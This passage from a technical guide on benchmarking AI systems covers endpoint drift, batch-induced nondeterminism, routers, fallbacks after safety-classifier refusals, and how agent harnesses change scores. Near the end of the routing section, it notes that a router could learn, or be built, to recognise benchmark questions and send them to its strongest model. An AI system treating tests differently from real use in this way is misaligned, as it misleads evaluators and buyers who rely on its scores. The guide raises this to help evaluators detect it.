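When the team put the RunPod score into the table instead, Qwen3.8-27B dropped below GPT-5.6 Luna, and the second and third tiers merged into one group of six. Working down the table, a system starts a new tier only if the interval for its difference from every member of the current tier excludes zero. At the two boundaries around Qwen3.8-27B, the intervals excluded zero by 0.11 and 0.05 points, and neither boundary remains after correcting for 55 simultaneous comparisons. The data therefore didn't support the distinction between these tiers even before the swap, and Stenstrom and colleagues treat the top nine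 systems as a single group.

All the authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses and built the tasks while testing its own products. None of those products appears in the table, but the tasks may still favour systems that resemble them. The tasks are private, so outsiders cannot check them. Outsiders also cannot repeat the Provider P run, because that company's terms forbid benchmarking and the team withheld its name. The study is good evidence that two systems with the same model name can differ by tens of points, but it gives little idea of how large route effects usually are, especially for short requests that any host can handle.

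It also does not distinguish between the causes. Stenstrom and colleagues designed an experiment to separate them, which would run Qwen3.8-27B in five set-ups that vary the inference software (the program that runs the weights), the precision and the host. They had not carried it out when they published. They cite a 2026 paper by Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, *The Silent Hyperparameter*, for the finding that changing only the inference software shifts measured accuracy for identical weights. If two models' scores differ by less than that shift, changing the software for one of them can reverse their order.

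### The same request on the next day

Zhu and Zhang wanted to use a model to judge other models' work, and first checked whether it would give the same judgment twice. In each request, the judge, a dated version of a Qwen model, ranked ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem. They sent 100 such requests at temperature zero, waited at least 24 hours, and sent exactly the same bytes again. Their preregistered plan required at least 99% of the rankings to match exactly, but only 78% did.

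The returned model name, the reason for stopping and every other recorded field were the same for all 100 requests on both days, so nothing in the replies indicated a change.

They tested the natural explanation, an overnight update, by sending the same 100 requests in five sessions a day on two days. Pairs of sessions from the same day agreed on a median of 80.5% of rankings, and pairs from different days on 80.0%. A second round over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. The endpoint was about as inconsistent within a day as between days. However, agreement within a day ranged from 78.0% to 82.5% across days, and nothing they recorded beforehand distinguished the worst day.

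Other providers had the same problem. In 4,000 requests spread over four companies, the median agreement within a day was 74.0% for a Mistral model, 77.5% for Qwen, 85.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 87.9% for a DeepSeek model. Some providers return a "fingerprint", a code meant to identify the serving configuration, but it didn't predict which answers would match. Mistral and Qwen returned none. OpenAI returned 19 codes in one day, and rankings with the same code agreed slightly less often than rankings with different codes (85.4% against 88.4%). DeepSeek returned the same code throughout, but its rankings still differed about an eighth of the time.

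Ordinary benchmark scores are probably more stable than these percentages suggest. A ranking of ten fails to match if just two neighbours swap places, and half of the 22 mismatches in the first replay were a single swap of this kind. The judge chose the same winner in 95 of the 100 cases and kept the order of 98.6% of all pairs. Zhu and Zhang had also built the tasks in a way that made many candidates almost equally good.

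For a benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong, a simple formula gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a fraction d of the marks on n tasks changes from one run to the next, independently and with gains as likely as losses. The difference between the two runs' scores then has a standard error of

√(d/n)

If 10% of marks change between two runs of an unchanged system on 400 tasks, the standard deviation of the difference in scores is √(0.10/400), or 1.6 percentage points. The two scores would often differ by a point or two and occasionally by more than three.

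### How other people's requests change an answer

Hosts process requests from many customers in batches because the hardware works more efficiently that way. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, and it can affect the answer even though the requests never share any text.

To choose each token, a model calculates a score for every possible next token using very long sums. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 1000, because each step rounds back down, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 1001. Common inference software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same request can produce slightly different token scores depending on how busy the server is. At temperature zero, the model takes the token with the highest score. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference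 can change which one it takes, and the model then continues from different text.

Zhu and Zhang take this explanation from a 2025 report by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. Batch-invariant software fixes the problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but this makes it slower.

They tried the remedy with an open model on their own hardware. When requests went through one at a time, 98.7% of the well-formed rankings matched from one pass to the next, far more than on any shared endpoint but short of the exact repetition expected in theory. With eight other streams of requests running at once, agreement fell to 89.3%, still slightly better than the best shared endpoint. If malformed rankings count as disagreements, the figure under load is 83.0%, well within the range of the shared endpoints.

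So heavy traffic can produce about as much inconsistency as Zhu and Zhang found at commercial providers. This does not show that traffic was the cause there, and they do not claim it was. They tested one model, one kind of graphics card and one pattern of load, and did not record the version of the hardware driver. Someone who runs her own models also creates load when she sends requests in parallel. If she speeds up Birch's run by sending eight tasks at a time but runs another self-hosted model one task at a time, she has introduced a difference in load that cannot be seen from the models' names.

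### The snapshot-identity ladder

Zhu and Zhang turn these results into a three-level ladder. An evaluator reports the level beside each score, as she would the temperature.

| Level | What she can identify | What she can claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model name only | How the endpoint behaved while she was testing it |
| L1 | A snapshot or deployment that the provider has pinned | The weights stayed the same; the answers may not have |
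| L2 | The hash of weights she runs herself, with batch-invariant software and a recorded software version and class of hardware | Repeated requests agree far more often than on a shared endpoint while the machine is quiet; exact repetition only if she has checked it |

A date in a model's name is not enough to put an evaluation at L1, the second level. Zhu and Zhang put their own campaigns at L0 even though the judge's name included a date, because nothing the endpoint returned identified the deployment behind it. Many careful evaluators will believe they are at L1. That level is enough to support a claim about a particular set of weights, provided the developer keeps its word, but not a claim that someone else could reproduce the answers exactly.

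There is little evidence for the upper levels. The evidence for L1 is providers' documentation and the DeepSeek model, whose constant fingerprint resembles a pinned deployment. For L2, it is the single self-hosted test. The order of the levels is still sensible, because each one removes a source of change that the level below allows.

A ranking of two systems is limited by the one with the weaker identity. If Birch runs on the evaluator's own machines at L2 and Alder is an L0 endpoint, she can rank them for the weeks in which she tested both, but she can't extend that ranking to next spring, however well she has documented Birch.

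### Changes that last

Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes most of the random variation within an afternoon, but it does not remove a lasting change in the model's behavior. Repeating the run on the same day will not reveal such a change.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) looked for lasting changes over 13 months. Models from five providers acted as venture investors. Each read a startup pitch, decided whether to fund it, and set an amount. Within each part of the study, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, so that differences in funding would reveal bias by gender, origin or education. The tests took place in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 and used 248,400 requests in all.

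Of the four models tested in the first round, only one was still available under the same identifier a year later. The providers had retired two, and a third was no longer offered by the service through which Facchini reached it. The remaining model still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Anyone relying on the 2025 audit would have known the direction of the bias but overestimated its size, and nothing in the replies would have revealed the change. This result shows that a model's behaviour can change while its identifier stays the same, though one model is too few to show how common such changes are.

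Facchini distinguishes version drift, in which the provider keeps the model but serves it differently, from product drift, in which the identifier comes to refer to a different model or to none. When the identifier still works, only the provider can reliably tell the two apart. An evaluator who finds a shift can therefore report that the endpoint changed but should not say that the developer retrained the model.

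Replacing a retired model with its official successor doesn't solve the problem. The successors in the study also favoured elite universities, but by different amounts, and one did so in deciding whether to fund rather than how much to give. Evaluators also can't count on hearing about a retirement in time. The providers' notice periods ranged from none to six months, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider had not kept to its stated period.

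*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) treats the model version, the form of the request and the serving date as parts of the measured system. The study put moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, with 1,353,104 separate requests. Huang calculated the uncertainty intervals by resampling the dilemmas, of which there were at most 18 in any comparison, because more answers to one dilemma don't show how a model would answer a new one. Similarly, sending more requests in one week makes the estimate for that week more precise but doesn't show how the system would behave in another week.

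### Rules for endpoints, run order and repeat runs

The safest course is to treat endpoints on different hosts as different systems, as Stenstrom and colleagues do, even if their scores agree. Hosts with equal total scores can have opposite strengths. For example, one may handle long answers well while the other handles many images well.

Two addresses at the same host, for instance in different regions, are harder to judge. An evaluator can treat them as one system if every field in their identity records matches, the host confirms that both serve the same deployment, and a trial supports it. In the trial, she sends the same 100 requests twice to each address. If answers from different addresses match about as often as repeated answers from one address, she has no evidence of a difference beyond ordinary noise. She needs to decide beforehand how far the two match rates may differ, after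 running a pilot to see how noisy the endpoint is. Zhu and Zhang allowed three percentage points when they compared agreement within days and between days. Passing the trial supports merging the addresses only for the kind of task tested.

The order of the runs matters because systems can share a source of error. Suppose that Alder and Birch are equally good and a judge model marks their answers. The evaluator tests Alder on Monday and Tuesday and Birch on Wednesday and Thursday. On Tuesday night, the judge's provider makes a change that leaves the judge stricter and lowers any system's score by four points. Alder scores 70% and Birch 66%, entirely because of when they were tested. If the evaluator had divided the tasks into ten blocks and run both systems on each block before moving to the next, the change would have lowered both scores by about two points, to 68%.

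She can randomize which system goes first in each block and save the random seed in the plan. Running the two close together also means they are tested at similar times of day. Blocks help her locate a change that affects only Alder's endpoint, but they don't remove it. If Alder scores about as well as Birch for five blocks and worse in the next five, she has a date to investigate, though a harder set of tasks could produce the same pattern. Repeating a few tasks in every block would help her tell the two explanations apart.

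For evaluations that continue for months, she needs a reference system that she can re-run to check whether the test still gives the same results. Birch on her own machines is a good choice because she can keep its weights and software unchanged. She should re-run it whenever she adds a system to an existing table, updates the harness or changes the marker, and otherwise at a fixed interval. If its score moves by more than it did between repeated runs at the start, something on her side has changed, and she should keep the old scores out of the new ranking until she knows what.

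Every hosted system in the table needs its own repeat test, because a steady score for Birch cannot show that Alder's developer has not changed Alder. Facchini recommends running new audits when the model changes instead of on a schedule. This makes sense for announced retirements and for a change in the returned name, but an unannounced change would not trigger an audit, so a regular test is also necessary. It need not cost much. Zhu and Zhang paid less than a third of a yuan for their 100 next-day replays, although those requests were short. One full run of the IB² tasks cost between $2.43 and $89.02, depending on the system.

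A small repeat test finds only large changes. If 10% of marks change by chance, the standard error on 100 tasks is √(0.10/100), or 3.2 points, so the test can reliably detect only shifts well above six points. If the scores of Alder and a new system differ by less than that, the evaluator has to run Alder on the full set again, in blocks alongside the new system. If Alder's snapshot is no longer available, the report shows its old score, with its date, beside the new results but leaves it out of their ranking.

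## Systems that route requests between models

In a routed system, several models answer by design, so an evaluator does not stop the run when the model changes, as she would with an endpoint pinned to one model. She still has to find out which model answered each question, because the score depends on how many questions reach the best model.

### Four kinds of routed system

| Kind | How the system picks a model | What the evaluator can see | What she records |
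|---|---|---|---|
| Declared map | A written rule assigns each type of task to one model | The whole rule, before the run | The map, and an identity record for each model |
| Learned selector | A trained program picks a model for each request | Often the chosen model, seldom the reason | The selector's version and settings, its list of models, and the choice and cost for every request |
| Fallback | A second model answers if the first refuses or fails | Usually the model that answered, in the reply or a log | The trigger, the permitted second models, and who answered each request |
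| Hidden router | A product picks among several models behind one name | The answer, its length and the delay | Product name, dates, subscription plan, settings, and how many requests she had already sent |

Some systems use a learned model for one step of routing and written rules for another. *Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for financial customer service in which a language model proposes a service and ordinary code then applies versioned rules to allow or block it. The software stores the proposal and the rule version, so an engineer can rerun the rule check later without calling the model. Any router with written rules could keep the same record.

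### The score of a mixture

Suppose a routed system attempts n tasks, and model k receives n_k of them and gets a fraction a_k right. The number of correct answers is the sum of n_k × a_k over all the models. Dividing by n gives the score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … , where w_k = n_k/n

Here w_k is the share of tasks sent to model k, and a_k is that model's accuracy on those tasks alone. A small model that receives only easy questions can have a high a_k and still do badly on the full benchmark.

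A hypothetical router sends each request to one of two models. The stronger model gets 90% of its requests right and the weaker 70%. At one company, 80% of requests go to the stronger model, and the router scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86%. At another, where the router classifies more requests as simple, only 30% go to the stronger model, and the score is 76%. A fixed system that scores 80% at both companies ranks below the router at the first company and above it at the second. The router scores higher only when the stronger model handles more than half the requests. An evaluator should therefore rank a routed system against a fixed one only for a stated mix of tasks.

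She also has to state the cost, and to run each component model by itself on all the tasks. Suppose the stronger model costs $10 per thousand requests and the weaker $1. The results at the first company might look like this:

| System | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model alone | 87% | $10.00 |
| Router | 86% | $8.20 |
| Random choice, 80% to the stronger model | 82% | $8.20 |
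| Weaker model alone | 62% | $1.00 |

The random choice is a useful baseline. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) explains that picking one of two models with probability p gives an expected accuracy and cost that are weighted averages of the two models' values. Varying p traces a straight line between the models on a plot of accuracy against cost, and a router below that line does worse than choosing at random. The invented router is four points above the line. It is one point less accurate than its stronger model but costs 18% less, which some buyers would accept and others wouldn't.

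The router scores 86%. Its stronger model scores 87% on all the tasks and 90% on those it received, while its weaker model scores 62% and 70%. Listing the router's score under either model's name would therefore be wrong.

### A map declared before the run

The GLM entry in the IB² study used a declared map from task groups to models. GLM-5V-Turbo handled two of the seven groups (image-only pages and charts), and GLM-5.2 handled the other five. Stenstrom and colleagues allow a single row for such a pair only if both models pass the entry checks.

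A reader can take the entry's score of 41.10 apart using the published group scores. GLM-5V-Turbo averaged 56.9 on its two groups and GLM-5.2 averaged 34.8 on its five, so

(2/7 × 56.9) + (5/7 × 34.8) ≈ 41.1

Each group of tasks counts equally, so the weights here are shares of the total score. GLM-5V-Turbo handled 44 of the 128 tasks, or 34%, but its two groups account for 29% of the weight. A buyer with no images or charts to process can drop those two groups and use the resulting score of 34.8.

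The two averages do not show that GLM-5V-Turbo is the better model, since the models worked on different tasks. GLM-5.2's average also includes 5.00 for tool use and 0.00 for database work. The forbidden extra prose spoiled 17 of the 18 tool tasks, and on nine of the 12 database tasks, GLM-5.2 kept calling tools until it ran out of turns. Neither model ran on all seven groups, so the study does not compare the pair with either model alone.

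### What router benchmarks rank

A router benchmark can rank rules for choosing a model, or it can rank each rule together with the models it chooses from. In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked rules and models together. They tested nine open-source routers and three commercial ones on 8,400 questions from 23 existing datasets, covering 44 subject categories. They also ran 42 models on every question and classed a question as hard if at most four got it right. When they could see which model a router chose, they ran that model themselves, and they reused stored answers where routers had picked the same model. This keeps chance differences between answers from the same model out of the comparison.

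They combine accuracy A and a cost score C into one number:

S = (1 + β)AC / (βA + C)

C runs from 0, for a router that costs $200 per thousand questions, to 1, for one that costs $0.0044. Each doubling of the price lowers C by about 0.065. The weight β is 0.1 by default, which favours accuracy. With that value, the invented router above scores 0.734 and its stronger model alone scores 0.730. If β is 0.01, the order reverses, with the router at 0.844 and the stronger model at 0.852. An evaluator who uses a combined score has to fix the weight before she sees the results.

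Lu and colleagues also compared each router with the best model on its own list. Most routers had about the same accuracy as that model at about the same cost, which suggests that they rarely benefited from the cheaper models. Two routers, vLLM-SR and CARROT, cut the cost by roughly 35% and lost less than 2% of the accuracy. NIRT-BERT only matched its best model's accuracy but cost 378% as much.

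The overall leaderboard is less reliable. It puts Microsoft's Azure router first, GPT-5 seventh and the commercial router Not Diamond twelfth. Lu and colleagues describe the order as an average of six separate ranks, but GPT-5 has only one of the six. Several of the measures require knowing which model a router chose, and some commercial routers return only the answer. The printed order also doesn't match the averages. MIRT-BERT has the second-best average but appears fourth, and vLLM-SR has the second-worst but appears fifth. The separate ranks are safer than the overall one, and any comparison that needs the five ranks GPT-5 lacks should leave it out.

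The lists of models differ too. RouterDC, which came last on the combined score, chose among seven small open models, while the Azure router could use OpenAI's GPT-5 family. A buyer can still rank the two as complete packages, but the scores aren't enough to conclude that RouterDC has the worse selection rule. *LLMRouter* (2026) describes a test bench for comparing selection rules, in which all routers are tested with the same queries, candidate models and metrics. For routers that split a task into parts, the cost includes every intermediate call.

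*LLMRouterBench* (2026) covers nine published methods and the commercial service OpenRouter. It makes one comparison on accuracy alone and another on accuracy and cost. Only one method appears in both, so most methods built to save money are not ranked on accuracy alone. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* tests all its commercial routers on the same declared mix of 800 questions, 100 in each of eight categories. One category is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, which probably make up far less than an eighth of any company's work.

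*The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routers with an "oracle", a hypothetical router that always picks a model with the right answer if there is one. The oracle gets credit for lucky guesses. If ten models guess independently on a question with four options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. The gap between a router and the oracle therefore overstates how much a better router could gain.

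### What "with fallback" means

Anthropic's recent Claude models come with safety classifiers, programs that can block requests on subjects such as cyberattacks or dangerous biology. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer using the company's programming interface (API) receives a refusal when a request is blocked. If the developer has switched on a fallback, another Claude model attempts the request instead. The reply includes the name of the model that answered.

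Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Claude Fable 5 this way for its Intelligence Index, which combined ten benchmarks at the time. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback, Fable 5 scored 64.9, the highest on the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The system fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, so the "with fallback" score measures the two models together.

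The mixture formula gives a rough estimate of how much the second model contributed. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, with 9% of the questions going to Opus 4.8, whose own score was more than seven points lower. If Opus 4.8 got 45% of those questions right, it supplied about four of the 53 points.

Opus 4.8 supplied far more on other tests. Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 once with the fallback answers and once with every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that its GPQA-Diamond score was 93.18% by the first method, which put it in second place, and 55.56% by the second, which put it in 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore answered almost 38% of the questions correctly, about two fifths of the pair's correct answers. On the overall Vals Index, the two methods differ by only 0.22 points, because few of its tasks triggered the classifiers.

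The formula can also reveal inconsistent figures. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with tools, Fable 5 reportedly passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, 17.6% of those diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that about 15% of tasks were diverted, but the same article gives the share of refused tasks as about 35%. If 35% had been diverted, the overall figure would be 21.0%. The article does not explain the mismatch, which an evaluator would have to resolve before using the overall score.

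The right way to score refusals depends on the question. A buyer who will switch the fallback on needs the combined score, and one who won't needs the score that counts refusals as failures. Neither score measures what Fable 5 could do without its classifiers. A score based only on the tasks it completed without the fallback doesn't measure that either, because the classifiers have removed particular subjects from the test. Rival models can still be ranked against Fable 5 on those tasks if they are scored on exactly the same ones.

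On 16 June 2026, after a revision of the index, Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5 "with Opus 4.8 fallback" at 60 and Opus 4.8 alone at 56. This is a valid comparison of a routed system with one of its components, provided the four-point lead is credited to the pair. A comparison with Claude Opus 5 is harder to interpret. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 61 points for Claude Opus 5 and 60 for Fable 5 with fallback. Biology and chemistry questions trigger a fallback in Fable 5 but not in Opus 5, so the one-point gap could come from the classifiers as easily as from the models.

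Row names don't always show whether a fallback was available. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* page calls the system "Claude Opus 5 (Max)", although Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 as a permitted fallback for that model. Claude Opus 5.5 has two permitted fallbacks, so even adding "with fallback" to its name would not identify which model was the fallback. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, all models on the index run under identical conditions. A second attempt by another model is a difference in conditions, even if customers get it too. The row should name that model and give its share of the tasks.

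An evaluator who runs such a system herself has several choices to fix in advance:

- She should name the fallback models. Anthropic also offers a default setting, but it doesn't publish the routing for each model, and its recommendations can change.
- Her check on returned model names has to accept the named fallbacks and stop the run for any other name.
- She should use the same streaming setting throughout. If a classifier interrupts an answer while the text is streaming, the second model continues from the first model's words, so one answer can have two authors. Without streaming, the second model starts afresh.
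- In tasks with many steps, she should log the model at every step. After a fallback, Anthropic sends later requests in that conversation straight to the second model for about an hour, so one flagged step can hand over the rest of the task.

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), keeps most of this record automatically. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks* guide, Inspect logs the requested model, the model that answered, and the number of fallbacks in each task. The count includes fallbacks by a model that marks the answers, so the evaluator has to separate those from fallbacks in the system under test. Without a fallback, a refusal is normally marked and scores zero, which makes it look like a failed attempt. Inspect can raise an error instead.

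### One product name, several models

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users saw one name, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The choice depends on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Fortune (2025) reported that many users had thought GPT-5 was a single model, and that many critics blamed the router for the poor reception.

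The evaluator's behaviour can change the mixture of models that answer her tasks. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of the models take over. Suppose she sends 400 tasks and reaches the limit after 300. If the full-size models get 85% right and the smaller ones 65%, she will report 80%, but a customer who asks twenty questions a day would stay under the limit and get 85%. She can spread the tasks over enough days to stay under the limit, or include the limit in the evaluation question if she is testing for heavy users. Her prompt template can also change the mixture, because an instruction to think carefully may send every task to the reasoning model.

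An evaluation can rank ChatGPT as a single system, and it should state the subscription plan, dates and pace of requests. OpenAI's system card gives the component models separate names, such as gpt-5-main and gpt-5-main-mini, and evaluators should report each model's scores under its own name.

### Routers that change, or that respond to the test

OpenAI continuously trains the GPT-5 router on signals such as when users switch models and which responses they prefer. The router can therefore change during an evaluation even if the models behind it stay the same.

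If the evaluator can see which model answers, she can send a fixed set of requests every day and track the share each model answers, which is a more sensitive check than tracking the score. Suppose the stronger model's share in the invented router falls from 80% to 65% while both models' accuracies stay the same. The score falls by three points (0.15 × 20). With 400 requests, the standard error of either figure is about two points, so she would notice the change in the share but could easily miss the change in the score. She should decide beforehand how large a shift in the shares will lead her to end the run and treat the router as a new system. If she has stored every model's answer to every task, she can calculate what the old and new routers would each score on the full set without sending the tasks again.

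If the router's choice of model is hidden, the evaluator can only keep the run short, alternate the systems in blocks, and limit the claim to the dates of the test.

A router may also treat benchmark questions differently from ordinary ones. Benchmark questions often arrive with no earlier conversation, four lettered options and the same closing instruction. A router could learn to send such requests to its most expensive model without anyone intending it. Lu and colleagues found that paraphrasing questions or adding typing errors often made the commercial routers and several academic ones switch models. Fallbacks also depend on content. Anthropic reports fallbacks in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average, while Artificial Analysis recorded them in 8% of tasks. Sessions and tasks are different units, but an index with many science questions would probably trigger more fallbacks. A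 developer could also deliberately build a router to recognise well-known benchmarks, and evaluators could not detect this from the answers alone.

To test for this, the evaluator can rewrite each question in a customer's words, keeping the correct answer the same, and send both versions. If she can see which model answered, she compares the share of questions sent to each model under the two wordings. Otherwise she has to rely on accuracy, answer length and delay, which are weaker evidence. With 200 pairs, if the two versions receive different marks in 15% of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.15/200), or 2.7 points, so she can expect to detect only gaps of more than about five points.

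Rewriting a question can also make it easier or harder. She can check by giving both versions to a fixed model, such as Birch running on her own machines. If Birch does equally well on both but the routed system does better on the benchmark version, the router is the likely cause, though the system's component models may be more sensitive to wording than Birch is. Either way, the benchmark score measures how the system handles benchmark-style requests, so a ranking for customers should use the results from the customers' wording.

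## Models and the applications built on them

Even an application with one model and no router can score very differently from that model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (July 2026) warns that a model with a strong leaderboard score may still fail once a company adds its own data, filters and search.

### What an application adds

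| Component | In a customer-service assistant | Possible effect on a score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Refund rules, tone, topics to decline | The model declines questions it could have answered, or misunderstands fewer of them |
| Retrieval | A search of company policies, with the results passed to the model | The right passage supplies missing facts; a wrong one misleads |
| Tools | Order lookup, refunds | New tasks become possible, and so do wrong actions |
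| Filters | Blocks on certain requests and replies | Fewer harmful replies, and some good ones lost |
| Memory | The customer's earlier messages | Answers depend on what happened before the test |

Suppose the assistant can answer a question only when its search finds the right policy. Its model answers 90% of questions correctly with the right policy in front of it, but the search finds that policy only 70% of the time, and a filter wrongly blocks 5% of good answers. If these failures are independent, the assistant gets 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%, of questions right. A rival assistant has the same filter and a weaker model (80% with the right policy), but its search succeeds 95% of the time, so it gets about 72% right. A test of the models alone would rank the first assistant's model higher.

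Applications also make different kinds of errors from the models they are built on. A model on its own may invent a historical fact, to take Singapore AISI's example, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments may process the wrong refund. A general-knowledge benchmark cannot estimate how often an agent will process the wrong refund.

Singapore AISI therefore advises evaluators to access an application as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, in an environment isolated from live services. The tasks should match the application's purpose, so a medical documentation tool should be tested on clinician-patient summaries rather than multiple-choice questions. Such tests are more useful to the people who run the application, but their results are harder to compare across applications. If a medical tool scores 80% on summaries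 and a shop assistant scores 80% on refunds, the equal scores don't show that the two perform equally well. Singapore AISI lists how to compare such results as an open problem.

In the same month, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued a best-practice document on automated tests of models. It leaves agents and adversarial tests of safeguards to other guidance. Its design principles include comparability and external validity (how closely test conditions resemble real use), which can conflict. An evaluator who gives Alder and Birch the same short, neutral prompt can rank them but learns little about how either would handle the shop's customers. If she copies the shop's prompt, search and filters, she learns about the shop's assistant but less about the models in other settings.

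### Separate tracks and paired names

In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose a contest in which the organisers keep the problems secret until every entrant has submitted a frozen model or system. The model track would accept models with minimal surrounding software and, by default, no tools, while the system track would allow retrieval, tools and other software under a budget. In their sample rules, a system may make at most three tool calls per task and search only documents that the organisers supply. Without such limits, an entrant could win the system track by spending more. Nobody had run the contest when they published. They expect differences in scores to reflect differences in models if everyone uses the same harness, which is too optimistic if the harness suits some models better than others.

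Safety testers already use a similar separation. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures how often a system gives unacceptable replies to prompts about potential harms. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, lists bare models separately from AI systems, which may include filters and other safety mechanisms. It defines a bare model as one with no external guardrails or moderation between it and the user.

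Separate lists for models and applications keep readers from crediting a model with the safety of an application built on it. Suppose model A gives unacceptable replies to 4% of prompts, and an application built on it has a filter that catches three quarters of them, leaving 1%. Model B, without a filter, gives unacceptable replies to 2%. The application is safer to use than model B, but model A is less safe than model B, and a company that builds on model A without the filter will get unacceptable replies to 4% of prompts.

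Leaderboards for agents usually identify each entry by both its model and its agent, meaning the software around the model, whether that is an evaluator's harness or a commercial application such as Claude Code. The official table for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks carried out through a computer's command line, has separate columns for the agent, the model, and the organisation behind each. One row is for GLM 5.1 running in Claude Code, and it lists Z.AI as the model's organisation and Anthropic as the agent's.

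Other organisations reduce the pairs to one row per model. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* gives the top three models' results in a single agent, Terminus 2, so readers can compare the models within that agent. Epoch AI lists only the best agent for each model version. This shows the best result known for each model version, but it favours models that people have submitted with many agents, since each extra pair is another chance at a high score.

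### The same model in a different agent

Six models appear twice in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 table, once with Terminus 2, an agent the benchmark's team wrote, and once with an agent from the model's own developer.

| Model | Terminus 2 | Developer's agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% (Claude Code) | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 78.9% (Claude Code) | +4.3 |
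| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) | −8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 69.7% (Claude Code) | +3.6 |

Models usually score higher in their developer's agent, but Gemini 3 Pro scores much lower in Google's Gemini CLI. The order of the two Gemini models therefore depends on the agent, with Gemini 3 Pro leading by 4.1 points in Terminus 2 and trailing by 4.4 in Gemini CLI. Each score has a margin of 2.6 to 2.9 points, but the page does not define these margins. If they are 95% intervals, both gaps are just larger than chance would explain. If they are standard errors, neither is. The table is out of date, but few public tables show several models in two agents each. A later copy, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, lists GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI first with 87.4%, and the benchmark has since reached Terminal-Bench 4.0.

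Reports of much larger effects need care because they can rest on few models or tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite swings of nearly 48 points for a single model on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task selection, in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, another public table of model-agent pairs. The copy of that leaderboard's data described below has only 26 pairs on this benchmark, from 24 models and two agents, so just two models ran with both agents. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on a 15-task customer-service test changed by 0.267, or four tasks, when only the agent changed. The paper estimates the noise in a single trial at 0.133, or two tasks.

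In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test and found that the choice of agent mostly had small effects. They repaired the SWE-bench Pro software tasks and ran three open models on all 642 of them in three general-purpose agents. One agent offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds, while the other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The gap between a model's best and worst agent was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Across all runs, the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the agent 0.3%. Token use differed more between agents, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one and 2.6 million in another.

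The result is good evidence that well-made agents can be almost interchangeable on tasks that a model solves easily. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks with every agent, which left little room for an agent to improve or worsen the results. But on the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 with one agent and 32 with another. None of the three agents came from the developer of the model being tested, so the study also provides little evidence about products like Claude Code.

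The agent's effect on scores may have shrunk as models improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the agent, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Because the second range mixes two versions of the model, it can't isolate the agent's effect. Changing the agent can also change which models are used. The operators of SWE-rebench, another software benchmark, suspect that Claude Code ranks differently from Claude Opus 4.5 because Claude Code passes some actions to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

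### Why more tasks do not help

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how far the pairs in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard support conclusions about models. They analysed 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 agents on nine benchmarks, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects lasting differences between models. With n tasks and a agents, it is

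reliability = M / (M + T/n + H/a + R/(n × a))

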